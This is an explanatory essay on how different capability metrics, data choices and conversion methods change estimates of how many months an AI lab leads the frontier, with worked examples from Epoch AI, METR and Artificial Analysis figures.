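# How the choice of capability metric changes estimates of an AI lab's frontier lead

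## What a frontier lead is and the four ways of measuring it

The frontier is the best score that any AI model has reached on a stated metric by a stated date. A lab's frontier lead is how far its best model is ahead of the best model from any other lab, measured either in the metric's own units or in months. People often quote leads in months in policy debates and in the press, for example that one company is four months ahead or that one country is seven months behind. The size of a lead, and sometimes who is ahead, depends on the metric.

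Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model that Google offered in mid-2025. According to Google's May announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, it led every leaderboard on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Google released an upgraded version in June and reported that it had kept first place there and was in the top tier on two sets of very hard exam questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) judged that Google had caught up with OpenAI at the frontier. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, also evaluated the model that summer. Gemini was well behind on METR's measure, the length of software task that a model can complete. The figures in *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page on METR's research, place Gemini behind models that xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released over the following two months,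 by a wider gap than two months of ordinary progress would explain.

All of these results can be correct. People liked Gemini's answers, and it did about as well as any model on hard exam questions but worse than its rivals on long programming jobs. How far ahead Google is depends on which of these results count.

Even when measured in months, estimates of one model's lag at one date can differ by a factor of about four. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to DeepSeek's own published results, the model was roughly as capable as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI included tests that are not public and fixed its list of tests in advance, which is a good reason to give its figure more weight.

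### Why people want a lead in months

Different metrics express a lead in percentage points, index points, rating points or hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that a value on its own capability index means nothing in isolation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Calendar time seems to avoid this problem, because we can find when a rival reached the same score without knowing what a point is worth, although converting a score gap into months involves its own choices. Months also allow comparisons between groups of labs. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also finds that models whose weights anyone can download have trailed closed models by an average of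 four months since January 2026.

One use of such figures is to judge how much a lab speeds up its rivals. A leading lab shows others which results are attainable, and the further ahead it is, the more competitors can learn from its products, its papers and the people who leave it. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Very small leads raise a different worry. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a comparison of American and Chinese models, points to game-theoretic work in which teams near parity spend less on safety. Its estimate of the gap between the two countries ranges from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the method,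 so whether they are near parity depends partly on how the gap is measured.

A lead is also time that a lab could spend on safety. A company that is months ahead can pause work on capabilities and use its staff, computing power and models to improve safety before a less careful competitor overtakes it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much of this time they assume. Plan A assumes ten years, which would require strong international cooperation. Plan B assumes one to three years, secured by the US government. In Plan C a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI systems take over run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These probabilities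 are one researcher's judgement, but if lead time matters even roughly as much as they imply, an error of a few months matters too. A disagreement like the one over DeepSeek V4, where estimates of the lead are two months and eight months, would cover most of Plan C's range.

When a lead is measured in months, the length of a pause can be subtracted from it directly, which isn't possible with a lead in index points. If rivals hold their pace, a lab with a five-month lead that pauses for two months keeps a three-month lead, while a lab with a one-month lead falls behind. Rivals might instead speed up when they see an opening, or slow down if they had been following the leader's example. When the effect appears also depends on which frontier is measured. A pause in training immediately affects the internal frontier, the best model that exists inside any lab. It may not affect the public frontier,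 the best released model, until the date when the next model would have come out.

### What gets a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. The tasks may be exam questions with known answers, or jobs such as rewriting a program in another language so that it passes a set of checks. A score depends on three things besides the model, so a report of "Gemini's score" needs to state them too.

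The first is the model release, a version of a model that a lab makes available on a particular date. Several releases can share one name. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared as an experimental model in the spring of 2025, as an updated version in May and as an upgraded preview in June, and Google planned to make the June version the stable one a couple of weeks later. A lead measured in months can shift by a month or more depending on which of these dates an analyst uses.

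Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. Google called its version "thinking budgets". A release has several scores on the same benchmark, depending on the setting, so comparing one lab's score at its highest setting with another's at its default would be a poor way to judge the labs. Careful testers report the setting beside the model's name. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 at "max" and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", and Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3-mini as tested at high effort.

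For longer tasks, a model also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, such as a command line, and returns the result of each action so that it can act again. METR picks a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. Most models have run in its standard scaffold, which METR altered slightly for OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The choice of scaffold can affect scores. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, tend to be lower than other testers', and CAISI thinks the likely cause is differences in scaffold, instructions and computing budget.

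### The four kinds of metric

The simplest metric is a benchmark score, usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Each benchmark has its own frontier, so a lab can truthfully report different leads by quoting different benchmarks. When CAISI compared four models, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in other languages. That was 18 points above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 34 above DeepSeek V4. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 tied for first at 96%, one point ahead of Opus 4.6.

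A composite index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, and there are two common ways to build one. The first is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category counting for a quarter of the total. Epoch AI uses the second method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from overlaps in which models did well on which benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included, and Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. This kind of index can compare models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks are saturated, meaning that top models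 all score too near the maximum for the test to separate them.

An arena rating is based on people's preferences. On a site such as LMArena, a user types a request, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and picks the better one, without an answer key. The site uses many such votes to rate each model on a scale like the Elo scale in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings reflects how often one would beat the other. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, a news article from spring 2025, describes this contest and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro led it. Some scores called "Elo" don't use public votes. CAISI uses the term for a capability estimate that it fits to benchmark results, and Artificial Analysis uses it for a test of office work in which other language models do much of the judging.

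A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it has paid skilled professionals to do the work against the clock. It then gives the model six runs at each task. Two things go in, then: how long each task takes a person, and how often the model succeeds at it. What comes out is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that the model would succeed half the time. (It also publishes a stricter version, at 80%.)

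A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours; when models succeed, they are typically several times faster. A model can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The set of tasks has also changed as models have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, using more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

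### Being first, being ahead and moving the frontier

Suppose Lab A releases a model on 1 March that scores 80 on some test, higher than any earlier model, and the next lab to reach 80 is Lab B, on 1 June. On 2 March Lab A ranks first, whether its margin is one point or thirty. It is also three months ahead, measured by the time Lab B took to match it. People often infer from this that Lab A brought the frontier forward by three months. That is a much larger claim about Lab A's counterfactual contribution, which is how much earlier the score of 80 arrived than it would have without Lab A.

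The contribution might be three months, if Lab B was working independently and would have reached 80 in June anyway. But if Lab B doubled its spending after seeing the March result, and would otherwise have reached 80 in September, then Lab A moved the frontier by six months. Its lead was only three months because its success sped up Lab B. If Lab A had hired its best people away from a Lab C that would otherwise have reached 80 in April, the contribution is one month. And if Lab B already had a model that scored 80 in February but saw no reason to release it, Lab A may have moved the public frontier but not the internal one.

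So a lab's contribution to frontier progress can be larger or smaller than its lead. A lab that has never been first can still advance the frontier by publishing a method that others use or by pressuring the leader to release a model earlier.

Metrics can supply a lab's rank and lead from existing scores and dates, but they can't show what model Lab B would have built if Lab A hadn't existed. Estimating that requires judging what the rivals knew, what they already had and what they would have spent, which is difficult even with good access. METR's study at Anthropic examined a narrower counterfactual, how much slower the company's research would go without help from AI. Newsroom America gives the result as a possible doubling of the pace. METR saw confidential evidence for the study, but still reports that much of it had several plausible readings and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's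 remained significantly uncertain.

The information needed therefore depends on why someone wants a figure in months. Estimating how much time a lab could spend on safety requires its lead, preferably on the internal frontier. Estimating what it would lose by slowing down also requires a forecast of what its rivals will do. Whether a lab speeds up its rivals depends on its contribution. Its lead is useful but limited evidence of that, since a lab that trails on every metric has probably not shown its competitors a result they lacked.

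## Choosing the models and turning a score gap into months

To estimate a lead in months, an analyst has to decide which models count, at what settings and from what date, and how to convert scores into time. Each decision can change the estimate by months, and some can change which lab comes out ahead.

### Released, restricted and internal models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on its index the next day, nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model. A week later Artificial Analysis brought out a new version of the index. Fable 5 was still first, with 60 points, but it was no longer available. The best models that people could use were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 55. Anthropic was therefore five points ahead of OpenAI if Fable 5 counted and one point ahead if it didn't.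 Someone choosing a product should leave Fable 5 out. Someone asking what Anthropic knows how to build should keep it in, since Anthropic didn't lose that knowledge when access ended. (Even the 60 isn't a pure score, because Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for some requests.)

Other models come out late, or only in part. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September it was planning a broad release that would at first reserve the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Trusted testers and ordinary customers could then get quite different scores from Astra on a hacking test. An analyst would have to choose which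 score to use, and whether to date the model from August, when OpenAI already had it, or from its later release to customers.

A lab may never release its best model. An Anthropic risk report from August 2026 describes an unreleased "Model 2" that staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, and had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were becoming so powerful that many employees doubted they could ever be released safely. This is good evidence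 that the internal frontier is ahead of the public one, but it doesn't show which company is ahead internally or by how many months. To estimate that, we would need scores and dates for both companies' unreleased models.

How long each lab holds a model back matters as much as the public lead. Suppose Lab A releases a model that scores 80 on some test three months before Lab B does. If Lab A held its model for one month of safety testing and Lab B held its own for five, then Lab B had such a model a month earlier than Lab A. In general:

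internal lead = public lead + (leader's holding time − rival's holding time)

The two leads are equal only if both labs wait equally long before releasing their models. A lab that is slow to release looks further behind than it is. The same problem affects comparisons between closed and open-weight (downloadable) models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low, partly because leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

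### Reasoning effort

A change in reasoning effort can shift a model's score by the equivalent of several months of progress. In October 2025 Epoch AI still gave each setting its own score on its capability index, the ECI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 with no reasoning before its answers and 142.4 when it could use up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the public frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that pace, the 4.4-point difference equals almost four months of progress. More effort doesn't always raise the score. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium effort and 148.5 at high effort, though the drop is more likely to be noise than a sign that longer reasoning did harm.

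Epoch AI later began giving each model a single score, regardless of its reasoning setting. In the October 2025 figures, Sonnet 4.5 was 7.6 points behind GPT-5 even with reasoning switched on, or about six and a half months. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the gap is 2.9 points, or about two and a half months, although neither model had changed. The new treatment of reasoning settings may explain only part of the difference, because Epoch also refits the index as new benchmark results come in.

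Labs also differ in how long they are willing to let their released models think. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, written when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's newest model, argues that OpenAI's lead on METR's time horizons was misleading because OpenAI was comfortable releasing models that take many minutes to respond, while Anthropic and Google rarely did. CivAI adds that both rivals "undoubtedly" had models that could think for as long, which is plausible, but it offers no evidence.

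For Anthropic, at least, the pattern had reversed by June 2026. Anthropic led by one point among available models, but at the settings that Artificial Analysis ranked, its Opus 4.8 took about 70% longer per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (6.4 minutes versus 3.7) and cost nearly twice as much ($1.78 versus $0.99). A comparison at equal cost could well have put OpenAI first.

### Which date

OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement adds almost four months to any lead o3 gave OpenAI. The earlier date is closer to when the capability first existed, but outside testers could only score the April version, which may not have been the one OpenAI showed in December.

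Release dates can be ambiguous too. Across its data sets, Epoch AI has dated the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March, 31 March and 9 April 2025. The day training finished would be the best date for tracking the internal frontier, but labs seldom publish it.

### Time to match

The most direct way to get months is to pick a score and compare the dates when two labs reached it. This is the time-to-match lag:

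time-to-match lag = date when the rival first scored s or more − date when the leader first scored s or more

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. No other lab had a model that scored as high on the ECI until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, so the lag was 352 days.

A lag can't be measured until a rival matches the leader's score, but people most want to know the size of a lead while it lasts. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on the ECI in June 2026. No other lab had matched that score when Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, so Anthropic's lead was known only to be at least twelve weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had come within 1.4 points after one month, which would probably have counted as a match under a rule that allowed for measurement error.

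Epoch AI avoids the problem by looking back from the follower. To compare China and the United States, it takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds how long it has been since the best American model was no better than it. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. This procedure gives the average of seven months and the range of four to 14. The 14 months are the time between GPT-4 and the first Chinese model to catch up with it, in May 2024.

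Looking back always produces a number, but that number measures how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The follower may need longer than that to reach today's frontier. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed it in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

Small differences in score can also change the lag a lot. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, o3 scores 147.1 and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 146.9, so the first rival to match o3 is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months after o3. In the data that Epoch AI used a few months earlier, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and o3 scores 147.3, so the lag is under three months. A shift of a few tenths of a point, far less than the margin of error, changes OpenAI's lead by a factor of two and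 a half. Epoch's one-point tolerance would remove this problem, since Grok 4 would count as a match in both data sets. But a tolerance also shortens lags in general, because followers no longer have to equal the leader's score.

### Dividing the gap by the trend

Another approach is to take the gap in points on a given date and divide it by the speed at which the frontier is rising. This is the trend-equivalent gap:

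trend-equivalent gap in months = 12 × (leader's score − rival's score) ÷ frontier's rise in points per year

Dividing the score gap by the frontier's yearly rise gives an answer on any date, even if no rival has matched the leader. But this assumes a steady rise, while the real frontier stands still between releases and then jumps. On 17 November 2025, Anthropic's best model was 3.4 ECI points behind the frontier, which is 2.9 months at 14 points a year. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, which put Anthropic 5.3 months behind. Six days after that, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap fell to 2.6 months. The companies' research is unlikely to have changed that much in a week. An average over many dates is therefore safer than a gap measured on the day of a launch, when most claims about a lead appear.

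The pace can change. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models advanced the frontier by only 6 points a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals 16 months, but at 14 points a year it equals just under seven. Fitting a single line through the whole period since 2023 gives a pace between the two, which is too fast for the early years and too slow for the recent ones.

### Time spent first

A third option is to count how long a model stays at the top:

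time first = date when another model scores higher − date when this model took first place

Epoch AI has tracked how long each model led the ECI. GPT-4 led the longest, at 352 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 98, o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes these figures as a sign of how long rival labs needed to match GPT-4 and how much fiercer competition has become. That reading works for GPT-4, since an Anthropic model displaced it. But Epoch AI counted models, not labs, and in about half of the later changes one OpenAI model replaced another. The time a lab stays in first place has therefore shortened much less than the time a model does. OpenAI's o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another from April to November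 2025. None lasted more than 61 days, but OpenAI was first for 216 days. It regained first place in December and kept it for another six months with four more models.

Time first also depends on how a lab releases its progress. Lewis imagines a lab with a much stronger unreleased model, which it can release all at once or through a hundred small upgrades. The technical advance is the same either way, but each small upgrade would hold first place for far less time than the single release.

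The size of the winning margin doesn't affect this measure, and some margins are tiny. In Epoch's September 2026 data, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, ending its year in first place. Epoch notes that several stays would be moderately longer if it only counted statistically significant changes. Which model is first can also depend on the data used. Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data, but was 0.3 points behind it in the data Epoch used for the study of time spent first. Depending on the data, GPT-5.5 Pro either lost the lead after 47 days or still had it.

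### The open-weight lag, converted twice

Open-weight models are a useful test case because Epoch AI has twice published both their lag in months and their gap in points. The table compares these figures with the trend-equivalent gap, calculated at Epoch's fitted pace of 14 points a year and at a slightly faster pace of 15.

| Period | Average gap | Lag that Epoch AI measured | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 14 points a year |
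|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | 7 points | 3 months | 5.6 months | 6.0 months |
| January to May 2026 | 8 points | 4 months | 6.4 months | 6.9 months |

The same models are four months behind by one conversion and more than six by the other. Most of the difference in 2026 comes from the rule for deciding that an open-weight model has caught up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these resamples, so it can be a few points behind on the central estimate and still qualify. The 8-point gap is the difference between the two best scores, averaged over every day in the period, with no such allowance. When Epoch requires the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag rises from four months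 to six.

On 28 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4. The frontier had last been below 151.6 on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so on the strict rule Kimi was a little over six months behind. Converting the 7.8-point gap at 15 points a year gives the same lag. If Kimi beat Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) in just over 5% of resamples, it would count as level with the frontier until the next stronger models arrived on 5 February 2026, and the lag would drop below four months.

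Both versions count from the day the frontier moved past the follower's level. Counting from the release of the model that the follower matched gives a longer lag. Kimi K2.6, the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5 in these data, came out more than eight months after GPT-5.

The October 2025 figures differ for another reason as well. Epoch AI drew one line for the best open-weight score over time and one for the best score of any model, and measured the horizontal distance between them at each score that both had reached. Scores that only closed models had reached dropped out of this average, but they stayed in the average gap in points. The best open-weight model with a score was then a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6, and GPT-5 was at 150.0. Ten points of the newest progress thus made the gap larger without making the lag any longer. (Epoch thought that this latest gap looked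 larger than it really was, because it didn't yet have enough test results to score some newer open-weight models.)

A pace of 14 or 15 points a year is also wrong for much of that period. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, a 7-point gap would equal a lag of 14 months. The estimates are rough, with 90% intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months for the lag and 0 to 14 points for the gap.

Epoch AI describes the open-weight gap as slightly larger in 2026 than in its earlier study. The one-month increase is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the choice of catching-up rule alone changes the 2026 figure by two months, and Epoch changed its averaging method between the studies. There is better reason to think the four-month estimate is too low, since Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers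 can't practise on.

### Whether points measure distance

Lewis has a more fundamental objection than any of these choices, arguing that capability scores can rank AI models but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. Similarly, if one pupil gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. We also can't tell whether going from four to six takes as much improvement as going from six to eight.

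If a score roughly tracks what the test measures, and what the test measures roughly tracks the ability people care about, the higher-scoring model is probably the better one. But the size of a score gap reflects the size of the gap in ability only if both relationships are almost exact. With AI they are not, and nobody knows how this distorts the gap. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters. For scientific discovery, any success rate above zero might be transformative, with further gains mattering less.

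Lewis finds that for all the main kinds of metric, the size of a score gap doesn't reliably measure the size of the capability gap. Elo-style ratings have a real unit, the odds of winning, but a model that beats another 99.9% of the time at coding contests is not a thousand times better at coding. Distances on the ECI depend on a curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and benchmark scores, and other curves fit about equally well. METR's time horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, so if minutes measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

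Lewis reports that Epoch AI maintains the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models seem. Lewis also concedes that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same and would mainly change the small intervals between neighbouring models. This is reassuring for estimates of long-run progress, but less so for estimates of a lab's lead, which is usually a gap of a few points between neighbouring models.

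A lead in months depends on how the score gap is converted into time. Suppose the frontier stands at 40 points in January, 50 in July and 60 the following January, and a rival reaches 50 in November and stays there. The rival took four months to match the July score. By the following January, it is 10 points behind a frontier that rises 20 points a year, so the trend-equivalent gap, which is the score gap divided by that rate, is six months.

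Stretching the top of the scale so that the 60 becomes 80 leaves every model's rank unchanged, and if only the ranks mean anything, the new scale is as good as the old one. The rival still took four months to match the July score, but it is now 30 points behind a frontier that rises 40 points a year, so the trend-equivalent gap has grown to nine months. The objection therefore applies to the trend-equivalent gap, which assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, but not to the time-to-match lag or time spent first, which depend only on ranks and dates.

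In practice, published lags still depend partly on distances between scores. The one-point tolerance in Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China is one such distance. The October 2025 average for open-weight models gave equal weight to every point on the ECI, so stretching the scale would have changed it. The 2026 method comes closer to using ranks alone, since it averages over days and considers only which model scores higher in each resample.

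Ranks also depend on which benchmarks an index includes. Lewis points out that adding a batch of hard coding benchmarks will lift a model that is particularly good at coding, partly because the index then measures something closer to coding. A lab that trails by four months on one selection of tests may trail by a different amount on another, or the leader may change.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading model is. Two models four months apart could do the same work with slightly different error rates, or the leading one could be able to break into a well-defended network when the other can't. Lewis advises asking narrower questions where possible. For the risk of cyberattacks, that means looking at recorded incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability rather than a general score.

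## Benchmark scores and weighted averages of them

A benchmark score is usually the average of many graded attempts. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at every task, and an attempt succeeds only if the result passes all of that task's checks. The score is the percentage of the 198 attempts that succeed, so eight more successes raise it by about four percentage points.

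The grading rule affects how far apart two models look. GDP.pdf is a set of 100 tasks on long professional documents, with about 13 criteria per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. Suppose one model meets 95% of the criteria and another meets 90%, with the misses scattered at random. Partial credit would put them five points apart, but under the all-or-nothing rule they would score about 51% and 25%.

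### Equal gaps are not equal gains

Even on one test with one grading rule, a five-point gain doesn't always represent the same improvement. A model that goes from 50% to 55% gets rid of a tenth of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 95% gets rid of half. Log-odds reflect this difference. If p is the share of tasks a model gets right, then

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Raising a benchmark score from 50% to 55% increases the odds of success from 1 to 1.22, a gain of 0.20 in log-odds. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the odds from 9 to 19, a gain of 0.75, which is nearly four times as large.

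The reason for using log-odds comes from the simplest model in the theory of exams, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. If all the questions are equally hard, a change in log-odds equals the change in ability. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so log-odds are only an approximation, and Lewis's objection that capability scores have no natural unit applies to them too. But near the top of a test, they are a better guide to ability than percentages.

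Faulty questions make scores near the top of a scale even harder to interpret. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, a perfect model scores about 97%. A model that scores 90% then gets about 93% of the sound questions right, and one that scores 95% gets about 98%. The gap between them in log-odds is 1.31, instead of the 0.75 calculated from the raw scores.

### What saturation does to a lead

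Suppose one lab stays exactly 0.5 ahead of its rival in log-odds while both improve. When the rival scores 50%, the leader scores 62%. When the rival reaches 90%, the leader is at 93.7%, and when the rival reaches 98%, the leader is at 98.8%. The lead shrinks from twelve percentage points to less than one, though the lead in ability hasn't changed. If the frontier rises by 1.5 in log-odds a year, the leader is four months ahead the whole time.

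By the end, this lead would be hard to detect. With a thousand questions, the twelve-point gap is more than five times the sampling error, but the last gap is only about one and a half times the sampling error, so the rival could come out ahead by luck. Dividing the gap by the trend doesn't help, because both numbers are now small and noisy.

Time to match has a different problem on a saturated test, where it can understate the lead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Another lab can at best tie the ExploitBench score, and it may do so long before its model is as good as Astra.

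Test makers respond by removing the easy questions. CritPt has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses only 40 of them in its index, having dropped the 30 that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would still get the other 30 right, their scores on all 70 would be about 84% and 78%, and OpenAI's lead would be about six points instead of 11.

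### Contamination, selective reporting and scaffolds

A model may also score well because it saw the questions, or something close to them, in training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Models received only the written description of a bug, without the code, and had to name the file that contained it. The best result was 76% on the benchmark's problems, but no more than 53% on problems from projects outside it. That gap is hard to explain unless the models remembered something about the benchmark's projects. But a model can remember how a well-known program is laid out without remembering the repair, so the experiment doesn't show how many points contamination adds to a score.

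Contamination distorts a lead only to the extent that it helps one lab more than another, and many people suspect that it helps open-weight models more. In the newest version of its index, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the share that uses private questions or answers to 60%, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from three points to 12. Harder tests probably explain more of that increase than private ones do, because the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public.

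Developers choose which results to announce. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model, with the near-perfect scores above. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 61 on the firm's index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra improved by six points on Humanity's Last Exam and guessed far less often when it didn't know a fact, but it lost about 80 rating points on a test of office work and two or three percentage points on tests of customer support, scientific programming and long documents. OpenAI's figures may all be accurate, but a reader who saw only those would expect a much larger advance.

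The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, counted 19 rows in Google's launch table for Gemini 4 Argon, with Argon alone in first place on 13 and behind on five. Google itself had tested Argon on ten of the rows. Two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had placed the model level with GPT-6 Astra and behind two Anthropic models on its index. A model can therefore be first on about two thirds of the rows its developer chose and still rank third or lower overall.

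The scaffold can matter as much as a new model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the common scaffold that Artificial Analysis uses for every model in its index. The firm also tests models in their makers' own coding tools, where Opus 5.5 finished ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 64% (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic's tool therefore seems to have added more than four points, though some of that could be chance, since four points is only eight successful tries. A common scaffold is fairer for comparing models, but the makers' own tools are closer to what customers get, and testing in them makes a lab that builds good tools look further ahead.

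### One test that reverses the order

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark has 3,000 factual questions, which a model may decline to answer. The firm reports accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly. In autumn 2026 the hallucination rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

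Accuracy ranks the four models in exactly the opposite order. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got the most questions right of the four and guessed the most, while Google's Argon got the fewest right and guessed the least. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more right than Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Opus 5.5 got about 65% right, a figure calculated from its other published results, while Carbon got 58% and Argon 48%.

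Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Carbon scores 54, Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Argon scores 46. Google's best model is therefore ahead of or behind Opus 5.5 depending on how the answers are scored. A student looking up a fact might prefer the model with the higher accuracy, while a hospital would worry more about confident errors.

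### Inside the Artificial Analysis index

The weights in a composite index determine how much each test counts toward the overall score. The Artificial Analysis index weights its four categories equally but the tests within them unequally. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5.0 on 27 October 2026, six models led at least one of the nine tests.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Leader at launch |
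|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Routine jobs across business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | Meta's Muse Wonder |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs at a command line | 10% | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
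| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks on a computer | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
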